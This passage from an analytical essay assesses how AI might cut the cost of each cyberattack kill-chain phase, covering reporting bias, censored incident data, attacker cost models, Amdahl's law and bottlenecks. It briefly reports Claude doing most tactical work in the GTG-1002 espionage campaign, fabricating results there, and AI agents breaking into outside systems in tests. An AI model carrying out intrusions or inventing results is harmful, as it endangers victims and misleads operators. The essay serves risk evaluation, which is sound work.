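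Red teams could also estimate the detection rate by quietly attacking many networks and counting how often the defenders notice. The estimate would apply only to attackers who behave like the red team.

The chance of detection also depends on who raises the alarm. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, outsiders told them 34% of the time, and attackers told them 14% of the time. Because ransomware crews announce themselves, their victims are much more likely to appear in the data than victims of spies, which inflates the share of the ransomware version of the last phase.

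The kill chain has no separate phase for evasion. Much of the work of evasion goes into writing malware that security software won't recognise, which is part of weaponization, and into hiding backdoors and their connections, which is part of installation and command and control. When stealthy intrusions are missing from the data, all three phases look cheaper than they are.

### Intrusions still under way

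Some intrusions are missing from the data only because nobody has found them yet. Statisticians call data censored when observation stops before the event of interest has happened. If ten quick thefts and ten espionage operations begin every month, and victims discover the thefts within days and the espionage after 14 months, a dataset that covers intrusions begun in 2025 and closes at the end of that year will contain about 120 thefts and no espionage.

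Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, measured these delays in a large set of American incidents. They estimate that organisations discover only 8–18% of incidents right away. Recent incidents with long delays aren't in the data yet, so a simple average of the recorded delays is too short. Sangari and Dallal therefore use older incidents to estimate the long delays, and then correct the number of incidents in each month:

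Corrected count = reported count / share of incidents that become known within that time

Suppose 30 incidents from a year ago are known so far. If 25% of incidents become known within a year, the corrected count is 30 / 0.25 = 120. This is the same inverse weighting as before, but the probability is easier to estimate because late cases eventually become known.

The raw counts fell after 2016, but the corrected counts rose. The correction factors were unreliable, however. When Sangari and Dallal used data up to the end of 2017 to predict what would be known a year later, they predicted too few incidents for the most recent months. In the same test a year later, they mostly predicted too many. Delays had also changed over time, so the delays for old incidents were an imperfect guide to the delays for new ones.

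An evaluator can avoid some of the problem by leaving out the last few years, at the price of older data.

A defender who stops an attack creates another kind of censoring. The e-mail attack of March 2009 never reached the last phase, so a spreadsheet might record that phase's cost as zero. Averaging in such zeros understates the last phase's cost. It is better to record the cost of an unreached phase as unknown and the cost of an interrupted phase as a minimum.

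### Timelines written afterwards

Investigators start from the damage and work backwards to the point of entry. Their account tends to show a direct path from entry to theft, leaving out the passwords that didn't work and the servers that contained nothing useful. These omissions make every phase look more efficient than it was, especially reconnaissance and the search inside the network. The minimum costs in DeepMind's survey leave out even more of these dead ends.

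Attackers also destroy evidence. Mandiant describes groups that clear logs and disguise changes to files, making it nearly impossible to work out when they stole data. Firewalls and similar devices have little storage, and investigators often can't examine them in the usual way. As a result, cost estimates for installation and the last phase are partly guesswork.

Public reports omit further details. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents in general, found few reports detailed enough for research, going through 584 before it had 15 that met its criteria. Even these tended to describe the investigation in less detail than people did in interviews, and some left out how anyone had first noticed the problem.

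Dates can also be wrong. Sangari and Dallal found large spikes on 1 January, presumably because people entered that date when they knew only the year. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) recorded two campaigns whenever two reports gave different starting months. If both reports describe the same operation, a cost estimate based on that list would count its reconnaissance and weaponization twice.

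Comparing several reports helps with gaps and contradictions. Original logs are even better, because they may include failures that an investigator had no reason to mention.

### What security companies leave out

A security company can only record the attacks it learns of. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of research on Australian small businesses, points out that an owner notices ransomware because the computers stop working, while spotting spyware or data theft takes active monitoring. Customer data from a company such as Symantec also over-represent people who are willing and able to pay for protection.

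The company then chooses what to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security companies and 71 by independent research centres. They recorded who and where the victims were, and whom each report blamed. They expected companies to prefer to report on attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a prominent attacker, because public reports advertise the companies' paid services.

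Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, meaning groups such as charities, activists and journalists, and 22 made these attacks their main subject. These numbers alone don't prove bias, since such attacks might be rare, so the researchers also looked at individual attackers. In one campaign by the Russian group APT28, civil society made up 21% of the targets, second only to governments. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority.

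Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists that cost its operators about $1,000. No commercial report had covered the campaign or the group behind it. A company published a report on the group six months later, after the attackers had become more sophisticated.

If companies prefer to report on new exploits and custom malware, published cases will overstate weaponization and understate the cheap deception that gets many attackers in. Even so, *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025), which draws on more than 1,500 technical reports, finds that many attackers used vulnerabilities that were already public. Attackers probably use known vulnerabilities even more often in unreported campaigns.

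Maschmeyer and colleagues formally interviewed only one threat researcher, and they say their data can't establish why companies omitted these cases. The independent centres they used for comparison deliberately focus on civil society, so combining the centres' data with the companies' wouldn't produce a representative sample either.

### How little the vendors' data overlap

Paying customers may see a different selection. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, studied the paid services of two leading vendors, to which they gained access because one of the researchers worked as an intern at a customer. Civil society was the third most frequent target in these reports, after government and finance. The companies may therefore know about many attacks that they don't describe in public. (The category also included international organisations, some of which can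 afford expensive protection.)

The team compared the indicators in the reports: internet addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of files. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attackers, but on average they had only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those attackers in common, depending on the type of indicator. The researchers matched indicators up to 360 days apart, which should have increased the overlap.

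In a broader comparison covering five months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3% of the second's. When both listed an indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much both vendors missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The second vendor has 13.0% of the indicators on the first vendor's list. If the vendors find indicators independently, this suggests that the second has about 13% of all indicators. By the same reasoning, the first has about 1.3%. Together they would have about 14%, so both would have missed about 86%.

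Bouwman and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and the vendors' findings may not be independent. The true figure is below 14% if both vendors mostly find the conspicuous indicators, and it may be higher if they serve different customers. The figure is also a share of indicators, not of intrusions. An attacker can use new addresses for every victim, so two vendors could know about the same campaign without having a single indicator in common.

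Several sources are still better than one. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that shared data on malicious websites. Existing detection systems had already identified 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so sharing added more information about the newer threat.

### What the catalogues miss

Researchers often use ATT&CK instead of reading thousands of reports. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) warns that such a dataset includes only the techniques that experts identified and reported. Coding the reports into ATT&CK loses more information. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) found 626 techniques in a wider collection of reports, and ATT&CK did not link 248 of them (40%) to any group.

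It is unclear which phase gaps in detection and reporting hide most, but reconnaissance and weaponization are likely candidates because much of the work happens where the victim can't see it. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) recommends combining several reports on the same campaign before extracting techniques. This can recover a technique that one report omits, but not one that nobody detected.

### DeepMind's thirteen attacks

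Rodriguez and colleagues looked for exceptionally damaging attacks in research collections, lists of major incidents, company publications and press reports, so their survey could include only attacks that had become public. They admit that judging damage is subjective, since a company may count sales as lost when customers only bought elsewhere, while damage to suppliers is easy to miss.

Choosing severe attacks is reasonable if the weights are meant for severe attacks. But an equally ambitious campaign that failed during delivery had little chance of entering the sample, so the survey probably understates the phases where such campaigns fail. It probably also overstates weaponization relative to ordinary crime, because damaging attacks more often involve custom tools.

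The data may also be censored, meaning that some recent intrusions are missing because they had not become public when the survey appeared in 2025. Only one of the thirteen attacks is from after 2021. The intrusion at Marriott began in 2014 and became public in 2018, so a similar one that began in 2022 might still have been unknown to the public in 2025.

Adding documented near misses would help correct for the missing failed attacks, and a separate sample of ordinary attacks would show how much the weights depend on severity.

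### Bounds and break-even points

Even when nobody knows the details of the missing cases, an evaluator can calculate how much they could change an estimate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this for databases of AI incidents, using a method from the economist Charles Manski. The evaluator fills in the missing cases with the lowest possible values and then with the highest, which gives a range for the estimate. The range is wider when more cases are missing.

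According to Ali and Hicks, the attackers' way in was unknown in 34% of Mandiant's cases from 2024. Of the cases where it was known, 34% began with an exploit and 16% with stolen login details.

| Way in | Share of known cases | Lowest possible share of all cases | Highest possible share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 34% | 22% | 56% |
| Stolen login details | 16% | 11% | 45% |

The lowest figure in each range assumes that none of the unknown cases began that way, and the highest assumes that all of them did. The ranges overlap, so stolen login details could have been more common than exploits, which would reduce the weight of weaponization. CISA's assessments of 121 organisations in the 2022 financial year offer some support, since assessors got in through valid accounts 54% of the time. But assessors may find it easier to use accounts than criminals do, and CISA's category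 may be broader than Mandiant's.

Bounds are less useful when almost all intrusions are missing from the data. If public records contained 3% of intrusions and showed an average of 18% of effort spent on evasion, the average across all intrusions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 97.5%. To narrow that range, an evaluator has to make assumptions about the missing cases and defend them.

A break-even calculation can then test whether a decision depends on those assumptions. In DeepMind's survey, weaponization averaged 36% of an attack's cost and reconnaissance 19%. Suppose that in the missing attacks, weaponization averages 5% and reconnaissance 30%. Reconnaissance would then have the higher overall average if the missing attacks made up more than about 40% of all attacks. That share is plausible for ordinary crime, where low-cost attacks are common, so an evaluator shouldn't rank weaponization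 first based on the survey alone. Weaponization is more likely to stay ahead of reconnaissance in the rare, highly damaging attacks that the survey was designed to cover.

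## Should time, skill, money or detection risk count as cost?

Which of these to count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Time, money and detection risk can all be expressed in dollars and added up, which works well for measuring how much cheaper an attack has become. Skill fits badly into such a sum, because an attacker who lacks a skill often can't make up for it with more hours. The choice can change how the phases rank, since weaponization may take the most work while actions on objectives carry nearly all the risk.

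### The four dimensions

Time can mean working time or elapsed time. If two people work on different phases for the same ten days, the attack takes 20 person-days of work but ten days to finish. Working time is a labour cost and adds up across people and phases. Elapsed time matters to an attacker with a deadline, such as having to strike before the victim installs a patch. Experts can estimate working time, but incident reports mostly record elapsed time.

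Skill is what attackers have to know, and researchers usually rate it in levels. A lack of it limits amateurs, but also companies like i-Soon, which apparently had few people able to break into a network. Someone who can do the hardest phase can usually do the easier ones, so an attack requires the highest skill level of any phase, not the sum across phases. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) also treats minimum skill as a separate measure from time, cost and probability.

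Attackers spend money on things such as exploits, servers and stolen access, and analysts can estimate this spending from prices. These costs constrain attackers who can't pay them before the attack brings in income. Money can often replace time or skill, as when a ransomware crew buys access from a broker.

Detection risk combines the chance that defenders notice the attack with what the attacker would then lose, such as access to the network, a secret exploit or, if the police can reach them, their freedom. Spies have the most reason to worry about detection. Ransomware crews mainly fear being noticed too early or identified by name. Red teams and tests of security products can provide estimates of the chance of detection, but the loss is much harder to estimate.

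### Adding everything up in dollars

A formula can combine these costs for each phase:

Phase cost = labour rate × hours + purchases + chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Skill enters only through the labour rate. In this invented attack, labour costs $200 an hour and the attacker buys nothing:

| | Weaponization | Actions on objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Labour cost | $20,000 | $2,000 |
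| Chance of exposure | 0% | 30% |
| Loss if exposed | – | $500,000 |
| Expected loss | $0 | $150,000 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $152,000 |
| Share of labour cost | 91% | 9% |
| Share of total cost | 12% | 88% |

An AI model that did the last phase for free would save the attacker $2,000 in labour. But if it made slightly more mistakes than a person and raised the chance of exposure from 30% to 31%, the expected loss would rise by $5,000, leaving the attacker $3,000 worse off overall.

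The ranking depends on the $500,000 estimate for exposure, which can't be checked against a price list. If exposure cost less than $60,000, weaponization would again be the more expensive phase. In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, Iannacone and Bridges (2019) prefer to express defenders' costs as a single dollar figure because it is easy to interpret, but they admit that accurate inputs are hard to find. They therefore test which inputs affect the result most, which they found earlier work rarely did. An evaluator who ran that test here would have reason to research the loss from exposure before refining the estimate of ten hours.

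The formula also assumes that a 30% chance of losing $500,000 is as bad as losing $150,000 for certain. A large state agency might see it that way, but someone who could go to prison probably wouldn't. Purchases can also be counted twice. If the analyst includes the full price of an exploit in the cost of an attack, they shouldn't count the exploit again as a loss if the attacker is exposed.

### One salary for every kind of expert

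The expert survey by Rodriguez and colleagues has no term for detection risk. It also uses a single salary of $500,000, which implies that more days of ordinary work can replace a scarce specialist. If the median expert assumed in the survey could never finish a phase, no estimate in days would be correct for that phase.

Suppose a group has one exploit specialist and ten ordinary operators. Each person works 20 days a month. Every attack takes ten days of the specialist's time and 40 days of the operators' combined time. If everyone earns the same salary, the specialist's phase is 20% of the labour cost.

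| | Share of labour cost saved | Attacks per month |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | – | 2 |
| AI halves the specialist's work | 10% | 4 |
| AI halves the operators' work | 40% | 2 |

The operators could handle five attacks a month, but the specialist has time for only two. Helping the specialist therefore doubles the number of attacks, although it saves less money than helping the operators.

Costing each role's time at its own salary would help somewhat. If the specialist earned $3,000 a day and the operators $300, the specialist's phase would be 71% of the labour cost, instead of 20% with equal pay. But a salary reflects scarcity only if the group can hire at that salary. Few people with these skills want to work for criminals, and a spy agency can't hire everyone who applies.

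Using a single salary is still defensible for a first survey, because nobody knows what most attackers pay, and guessing a rate for every phase would add errors. For tests of AI, Rodriguez and colleagues also propose measuring the required level of capability separately, along with completion time, success rate and the ability to repeat a task across many targets. But they would then combine such measures into one "cost differential score". It would be better to show the skill level separately in the final result. A future survey could also include a question about the lowest skill level a person would need to complete each phase.

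### Limits instead of sums

Haga and colleagues treat each dimension as a limit. In *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, their application excludes a type of attacker who fails any of five tests:

| Limit | The attacker is unsuitable if |
|---|---|
| Money | The lowest total cost is more than they can pay |
| Time | Getting all the resources takes longer than their motivation lasts |
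| Skill | A resource requires more technical skill than they have |
| Legality | A resource is illegal and they only use legal ones |
| Access | A resource requires inside access that they lack |

The application adds up money and time over the whole attack, but it checks skill, legality and access for each resource. One of its nine attacker profiles is a well-funded, highly motivated terrorist with minimal technical skill. If cost were a single dollar total, this attacker might look almost as capable as a state. With the separate check on skill, a single resource that requires more than minimal skill rules the terrorist out.

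The skill rule is too strict if the terrorist can hire someone, a possibility that Haga and colleagues mention themselves. As worded, it can also exclude an attacker because one alternative is difficult, even when an easier one would do. There is no limit for detection risk.

Limits such as a lack of skill or access can show whether AI would make attacks possible for new attackers, though they don't produce cost shares. If an amateur lacks both the skill for weaponization and the inside access for delivery, AI that removes only the skill barrier still leaves that amateur unable to carry out the attack. For each phase, an evaluator could count the types of attacker for whom it is the only obstacle, and give more weight to phases with higher counts.

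Another option is to keep the dimensions apart and discard only the attacks that are worse in every respect. The attacks that remain form a Pareto front. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) uses one to find the most damaging attack possible on any given budget. It could also compare cost with exposure:

| Attack | Cost | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 40% |
| B | $30,000 | 10% |
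| C | $50,000 | 15% |

C costs more than B and is riskier, so the evaluator can discard it. A is better for an attacker with little money, and B is better for one with much to lose. The dollar formula would favour B only if exposure cost the attacker more than about $67,000, but the evaluator can list both attacks without knowing that figure.

A single figure for an attacker's cost can leave out how that cost changes with the defender's spending. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) compares what attackers and defenders spend in a theft of money, in arbitrary units. The cheapest remaining attack costs 80 if the defender spends nothing, 90 if the defender spends 20, and 140 if the defender spends 50. Earlier methods gave only the attacker's cost against a defender with an unlimited budget.

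### Attack potential points

Laboratories that certify security products score attacks in a way that mixes sums and limits. Common Criteria (2022), the evaluation manual of an international standard for IT products, calls the result "attack potential" and bases it on five factors. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation to an industry body, gives the range of points for each:

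| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (less than a week) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-built kinds) |

Evaluators add the points and convert the total into a level. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from Sweden's defence procurement agency, lists the levels as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. In one of the stricter kinds of assessment, a product fails if an attacker with less than High potential could exploit it.

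Adding the points allows one factor to make up for another. An attack that takes an amateur more than six months, using only public information and standard equipment, with unlimited opportunity, scores 19. An attack that takes experts less than a week but offers very little opportunity also scores 19 (1 for time, 8 for expertise and 10 for opportunity). The two attacks get the same difficulty rating, although different people could carry them out.

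Attacks with several parts are harder to score. O'Donoghue complains that the smartcard version of the method hardly considers them, even though laboratories also apply it to other devices. He describes an attack on a protected part of a phone that combined four vulnerabilities, each worth six to eight points for the work of identifying it. Adding these scores gives 24 to 32 points, but counts the same expert and equipment four times. Using only the highest score gives eight points at most, even though the attacker needed all four vulnerabilities. Time should add up across the parts, while expertise and equipment should count once if the attacker can reuse them.

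The smartcard version separates the work of identifying an attack from the work of using it, much like the split suggested for SolarWinds between shared preparation and cost per victim.

Common Criteria also allows for technical change. When a certified product becomes part of a larger one, evaluators can skip its old vulnerabilities unless the attack potential required has fallen significantly, for example because of new technology. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic under the time factor. If they shortened an attack from more than six months to less than a week, the attack's score would fall by 18 points if the other factors stayed the same.

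### Where detection probabilities come from

*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) estimates detection risk for each step of an attack. It uses data from tests in which MITRE imitated the hacking group APT3 against security products from twelve companies. The paper treats the share of companies whose product detected an action as the chance of detection, so nine out of twelve means 75%.

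The researchers applied these chances to an invented attack that begins with a phishing e-mail and ends with access to a power grid's control equipment. In their Markov model, the chance of each next event depends only on the current step, and any detection sends the attacker back to the start. The weakest defender recognises only known signs of an attack, the middle one can also use specific alerts, and the strongest can also interpret vague ones.

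| Step | Weakest defender | Middle defender | Strongest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail arrives and the victim follows a link | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malware runs | 17% | 75% | 75% |
| Attacker obtains a password | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Malware contacts the attacker | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| Attacker moves to an engineer's computer | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Attacker finds the control equipment | 0% | 0% | 42% |
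| Chance of success without interruption | about 80% | about 10% | about 6% |

The last row comes from multiplying the chances of staying undetected. Against the strongest defender, the product is 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.83 × 0.92 × 0.58, or 5.5%.

At that rate, the attacker should expect about 18 attempts for each success. Most attempts end early, so the attacker runs the malware 18 times but looks for the control equipment less than twice on average. If each of the seven steps took an hour (counting the e-mail and the link separately), an undisturbed attack would take seven hours, with 43% of that time spent on the first three steps. With the repeats, it would take about 65 hours, with 84% spent on those three steps. Detection late in an attack therefore also raises the labour cost of earlier phases.

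Speed also matters, because an hour inside the victim's network can cost the attacker far more than an hour of preparation. In another version of the model, Outkin and colleagues used published research and expert opinion to estimate the chance of detection per hour, which was 5% once the attacker was in position. At that rate, the chance of detection is 40% over ten hours (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 23% over five. If detection meant a loss of $500,000, finishing in five hours instead of ten would save about $87,500 in expected losses, compared with $1,000 in labour at $200 an hour.

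The model leaves out part of the cost of exposure because it assumes that a detected attacker starts again with the same tools and is never arrested. An analyst could use the dollar formula to add the losses from abandoned tools and arrests, as long as the repeated work counts only as labour. The model also leaves out weaponization, although stealthier malware made in that phase lowers the risk of detection in later phases.

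The percentages are dated and show only how products performed against one imitated group in one round of tests. A defender who owns such a product may still miss the alert.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | What to count | How to combine the phases |
|---|---|---|
| Who can attack? | Skill, access and money needed in advance | Take the highest skill level, check access in every phase, and add the money |
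| How often can they attack? | Working time of the scarcest people, and money per attack | Add each separately and see which runs out first |
| How fast can they attack? | Elapsed time | Add the phases that have to follow one another |
| How safely can they attack? | Chance of exposure and the resulting loss | Multiply the chances of staying undetected |
| How much cheaper has the attack become? | Everything that has a credible dollar value | Add the dollars |

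The cost-collapse argument is largely about who can attack, since its premise is that AI will open complex attacks to people who lack the resources today. DeepMind's survey holds skill constant, so its cost shares are only indirect evidence of who can attack. An evaluator who uses them should add at least a rough skill level for each phase. Detection risk should also be recorded separately, at least for espionage, where an operation that takes few hours can still be too dangerous to attempt.

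## How much does automating one phase save an attacker?

Automating a phase can't save an attacker more than the phase costs. With the average cost shares from the expert survey, an attacker who got weaponization for free would still pay 64% of what the attack cost before. This rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is a good guide to how much cheaper a particular attack becomes. It is a much weaker guide to how many attacks will happen, because a cheaper phase can lead attackers to take on more targets and can make attacks possible for people who lacked the skill for that phase.

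### Amdahl's law

The law comes from computer design. In the 1960s, some engineers wanted to build faster computers by connecting many processors, and Gene Amdahl of IBM argued that they would gain less than they hoped. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were "housekeeping", meaning the management of data, which apparently had to run one step after another. A specialised machine might halve that share, he thought, but would hardly cut it to a third. Extra processors could speed up only the rest, so he put the limit for the whole machine at five to seven times the original speed. (Halving 40% leaves 20%, and 1 / 0.20 is 5. Cutting it to a third leaves about 13%, and 1 / 0.13 is between 7 and 8.)

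Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula is easy to derive by splitting a process into two parts. Let the cost of the whole attack be 1, and let p be the share of the phase that AI makes cheaper. The other phases cost 1 − p, and AI doesn't change them. If the phase becomes s times cheaper, it costs p/s. So:

New cost = (1 − p) + p/s

Speed-up = old cost / new cost = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

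For costs, a speed-up of 2 means that the attack costs half as much. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p), which is the upper limit on what improving that phase alone can achieve.

### What each phase could save

The next table applies the formula to the average shares from the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, changing one phase at a time:

| Phase | Average cost share | Speed-up if ten times cheaper | Speed-up if free |
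|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.94% | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.20% | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.60% | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Exploitation | 9.82% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Delivery | 8.30% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Command and control | 6.40% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Installation | 3.20% | 1.03 | 1.03 |

If weaponization and reconnaissance both cost nothing, the speed-up would be 2.2. The last two columns differ little, so once AI makes a phase at least ten times cheaper, the exact factor, whether ten or a thousand, has little effect on the total cost.

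Savings of this size wouldn't let a much poorer group afford a major operation. By RAND's budget levels, a crime syndicate with $1 million would need a speed-up of 10 to afford a leading state institution's $10 million operation. On the survey's average shares, making the four most expensive phases free gives a speed-up of only 5.7. Delivery would also have to be free, which would raise the speed-up to about 11.

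Individual attacks differ widely from the averages. In the nine attacks where weaponization was a bottleneck, it took about half of the cost, so eliminating that cost would roughly halve the total for a typical one. In the other four, weaponization took less than 10%, so the speed-up couldn't exceed 1.11. In SolarWinds, the most extreme case, the last phase took about 97% of the cost by the earlier estimate. Eliminating the cost of that phase would reduce the total to roughly a thirtieth, while eliminating the cost of weaponization would save at most 3%.

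Amdahl's law has the advantage of using only each phase's share of the total cost, because the total itself is much less certain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites an earlier RAND report, which Lohn co-wrote, in which cost estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular group can afford an attack still has to estimate the total.

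### How the bottleneck moves

When one phase becomes cheaper, the shares of all the others rise. If weaponization became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the survey's averages would look like this:

| Phase | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 28% |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 26% |
| Exploitation | 10% | 14% |
| Delivery | 8% | 12% |
| Command and control | 6% | 9% |
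| Weaponization | 36% | 5% |
| Installation | 3% | 5% |

Reconnaissance now takes more human-days than any other phase, although its own total has not changed. On average, delivery has passed the 10% threshold for a bottleneck, exploitation reaches it when rounded up from 9.82%, and weaponization has dropped below it.

The old weights would now mislead an evaluator because they would still give weaponization 36%. Another tenfold reduction in the cost of weaponization would lower the attack's remaining cost by less than 5%, while halving the cost of reconnaissance would lower it by 14%.

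Amdahl expected something similar in computers. He wrote that it was hard to foresee how engineers would get past the current bottlenecks, and that "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks". Still, engineers had overcome one after another. Bottlenecks in cyberattacks can be overcome too, so the survey's shares are best read as a starting point. The experts assumed an attacker without AI tools. If attackers now use AI to find flaws and develop exploits, the true share of weaponization may already be well below 36%.

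### The ceiling for GTG-1002

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign by GTG-1002. Taking that share as p, the maximum speed-up is 5 if p is 0.8 and 10 if p is 0.9. The ten-point difference doubles the maximum, and outsiders can't check the estimate. Both figures assume that Claude's part cost the group nothing. If it still cost a tenth of what it did before, the speed-up would be 3.6 for a p of 0.8 and 5.3 for a p of 0.9.

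The ceiling means that the same operators could handle at most five to ten times as many intrusions, provided they would otherwise have done Claude's share themselves. The campaign wasn't necessarily five to ten times cheaper, because the ceiling leaves out the cost of building the framework and running the servers. Each intrusion didn't necessarily finish that much sooner either.

Anthropic's percentages may also be the wrong input for the formula. In Amdahl's law, p is the automated part's share of the work before automation. Anthropic may have measured shares of the operation with AI, which can be very different. In one of its examples, Claude worked for up to four hours and the operator for up to ten minutes. If a person would also have needed four hours for Claude's part, the operator's time fell from 250 minutes to 10, a speed-up of 25. If a person would have needed 20 hours, the speed-up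 was 121. The ceiling of five to ten holds only if the 80–90% is a share of the work that people would have done without AI.

Whichever figure is right, the remaining human work limits how far such a campaign can grow. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate of perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the human part took 2 to 20 minutes. At that rate, a campaign would need eight minutes to two hours of a person's time, and one operator could supervise 4 to 60 campaigns in an eight-hour day. GTG-1002 attacked only about 30 organisations in total. Checking the results that Claude had made up probably took the operators much longer than the approvals, or something other than their time limited the group.

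Fully automated attacks would remove this limit, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. In February, the report judged that AI systems couldn't yet carry out long attacks reliably, because they lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from simple errors without help. That judgement soon became outdated, since AI agents broke into outside systems during tests later in the year. If people did none of the work, p would be 1 and the formula would set no limit. The attacker's limits would then be the price of running the AI and whatever the AI couldn't do.

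### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job stays the same. Gustafson objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people usually give a more powerful computer a bigger problem. His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's formula would allow a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. The team measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, and the sequential part had hardly grown.

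An attacker can enlarge a campaign in the same way. Suppose a campaign takes 20 human-days to prepare, with or without AI. Each target then takes five human-days without AI, or 0.1 with AI, which is the time somebody still needs to check the results.

| Targets | Human-days without AI | Human-days with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 70 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 520 | 30 | 17 |
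| 1,000 | 5,020 | 120 | 42 |

AI hardly seems worth using against a single target, but against a thousand it does the work of a large organisation. GTG-1002 had a similar cost structure because it built one framework and then attacked many targets in parallel. The speed-up in this example cannot exceed 50 (5 / 0.1), so the time people spend on checking eventually becomes the limit again.

Gustafson presented his formula as an alternative to Amdahl's, but Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two are identical and that the dispute arose from misunderstandings. The invented campaign supports his argument. With 100 targets, the work that AI speeds up takes 500 of the 520 human-days, or 96%. Putting that share and a fifty-fold improvement into Amdahl's formula also gives 17. It would be a mistake to apply the 20% share from an attack on one target to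 a campaign against 100.

### From cheaper attacks to more attacks

The number of attacks is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 1.56 and each attacker spends as much as before, there will be 1.56 times as many attacks. If the number of attackers also doubles, there will be about 3.1 times as many. But attackers may keep the savings, and something other than cost may limit them.

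The nine risk models by Murray and colleagues suggest that these other limits matter. AI increased the estimated risk in most of them, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed the most. The language models that supplied most of the estimates explained that more attempts would increase the risk of being caught by the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. In two of the risk models, one of state espionage and one of ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was lower with 2025 AI than without it, partly because the estimators expected the tools to hinder attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that the estimators' overly narrow ranges also contributed to this result, so it is weak evidence that AI hinders attackers. Still, a tool that creates extra work can make s smaller than 1, which makes the attack more expensive.

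Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied how people on underground forums discuss and use AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts. They argue that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because of dull work such as administration, customer service and turning the proceeds into usable money. None of this work belongs to a phase of the kill chain, so the phases' cost shares can add up to 100% and still omit it. For example, a crew that can launder only five ransoms a month gains little from being able to break into fifty companies.

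Criminals also compete for victims, hacked computers and customers. Hughes and colleagues use the term "saturation" for the limit this creates, and they found encouraging signs that it was slowing the spread of new AI-assisted harms. Expanding the campaign above from 100 targets to 1,000 makes sense only if there are another 900 worth attacking.

### When one stage sets the pace

A limit like laundering capacity requires a different calculation from Amdahl's law. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) models attackers and defenders as pipelines in which the slowest stage determines how many cases get through. It proves that speeding up any other stage doesn't increase that number. If two stages are tied for slowest, AI has to speed up both to increase it. If people must keep doing certain stages at their old pace, the slowest of those stages limits the number, however fast the rest become.

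The two calculations give very different results in the earlier example of one exploit specialist and ten operators. The specialist's phase is 20% of the labour cost, so by Amdahl's law, making it free gives a speed-up of 1.25. But it multiplies the number of attacks by 2.5, from the specialist's limit of two a month to the operators' limit of five.

After that, the operators are the slowest stage, so halving their work doubles the number of attacks to ten, whereas before it made no difference. The same test result for the operators' tasks can therefore go from unimportant to very important.

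Phetmanee's paper is pure theory and contains no data about real attackers. It also assumes that every stage runs at a steady pace and that the group can't move people from one stage to another. Real groups can retrain people, hire more or buy what they lack, so the limit is less strict in practice than in the theorems.

### Overlapping phases and hand-offs

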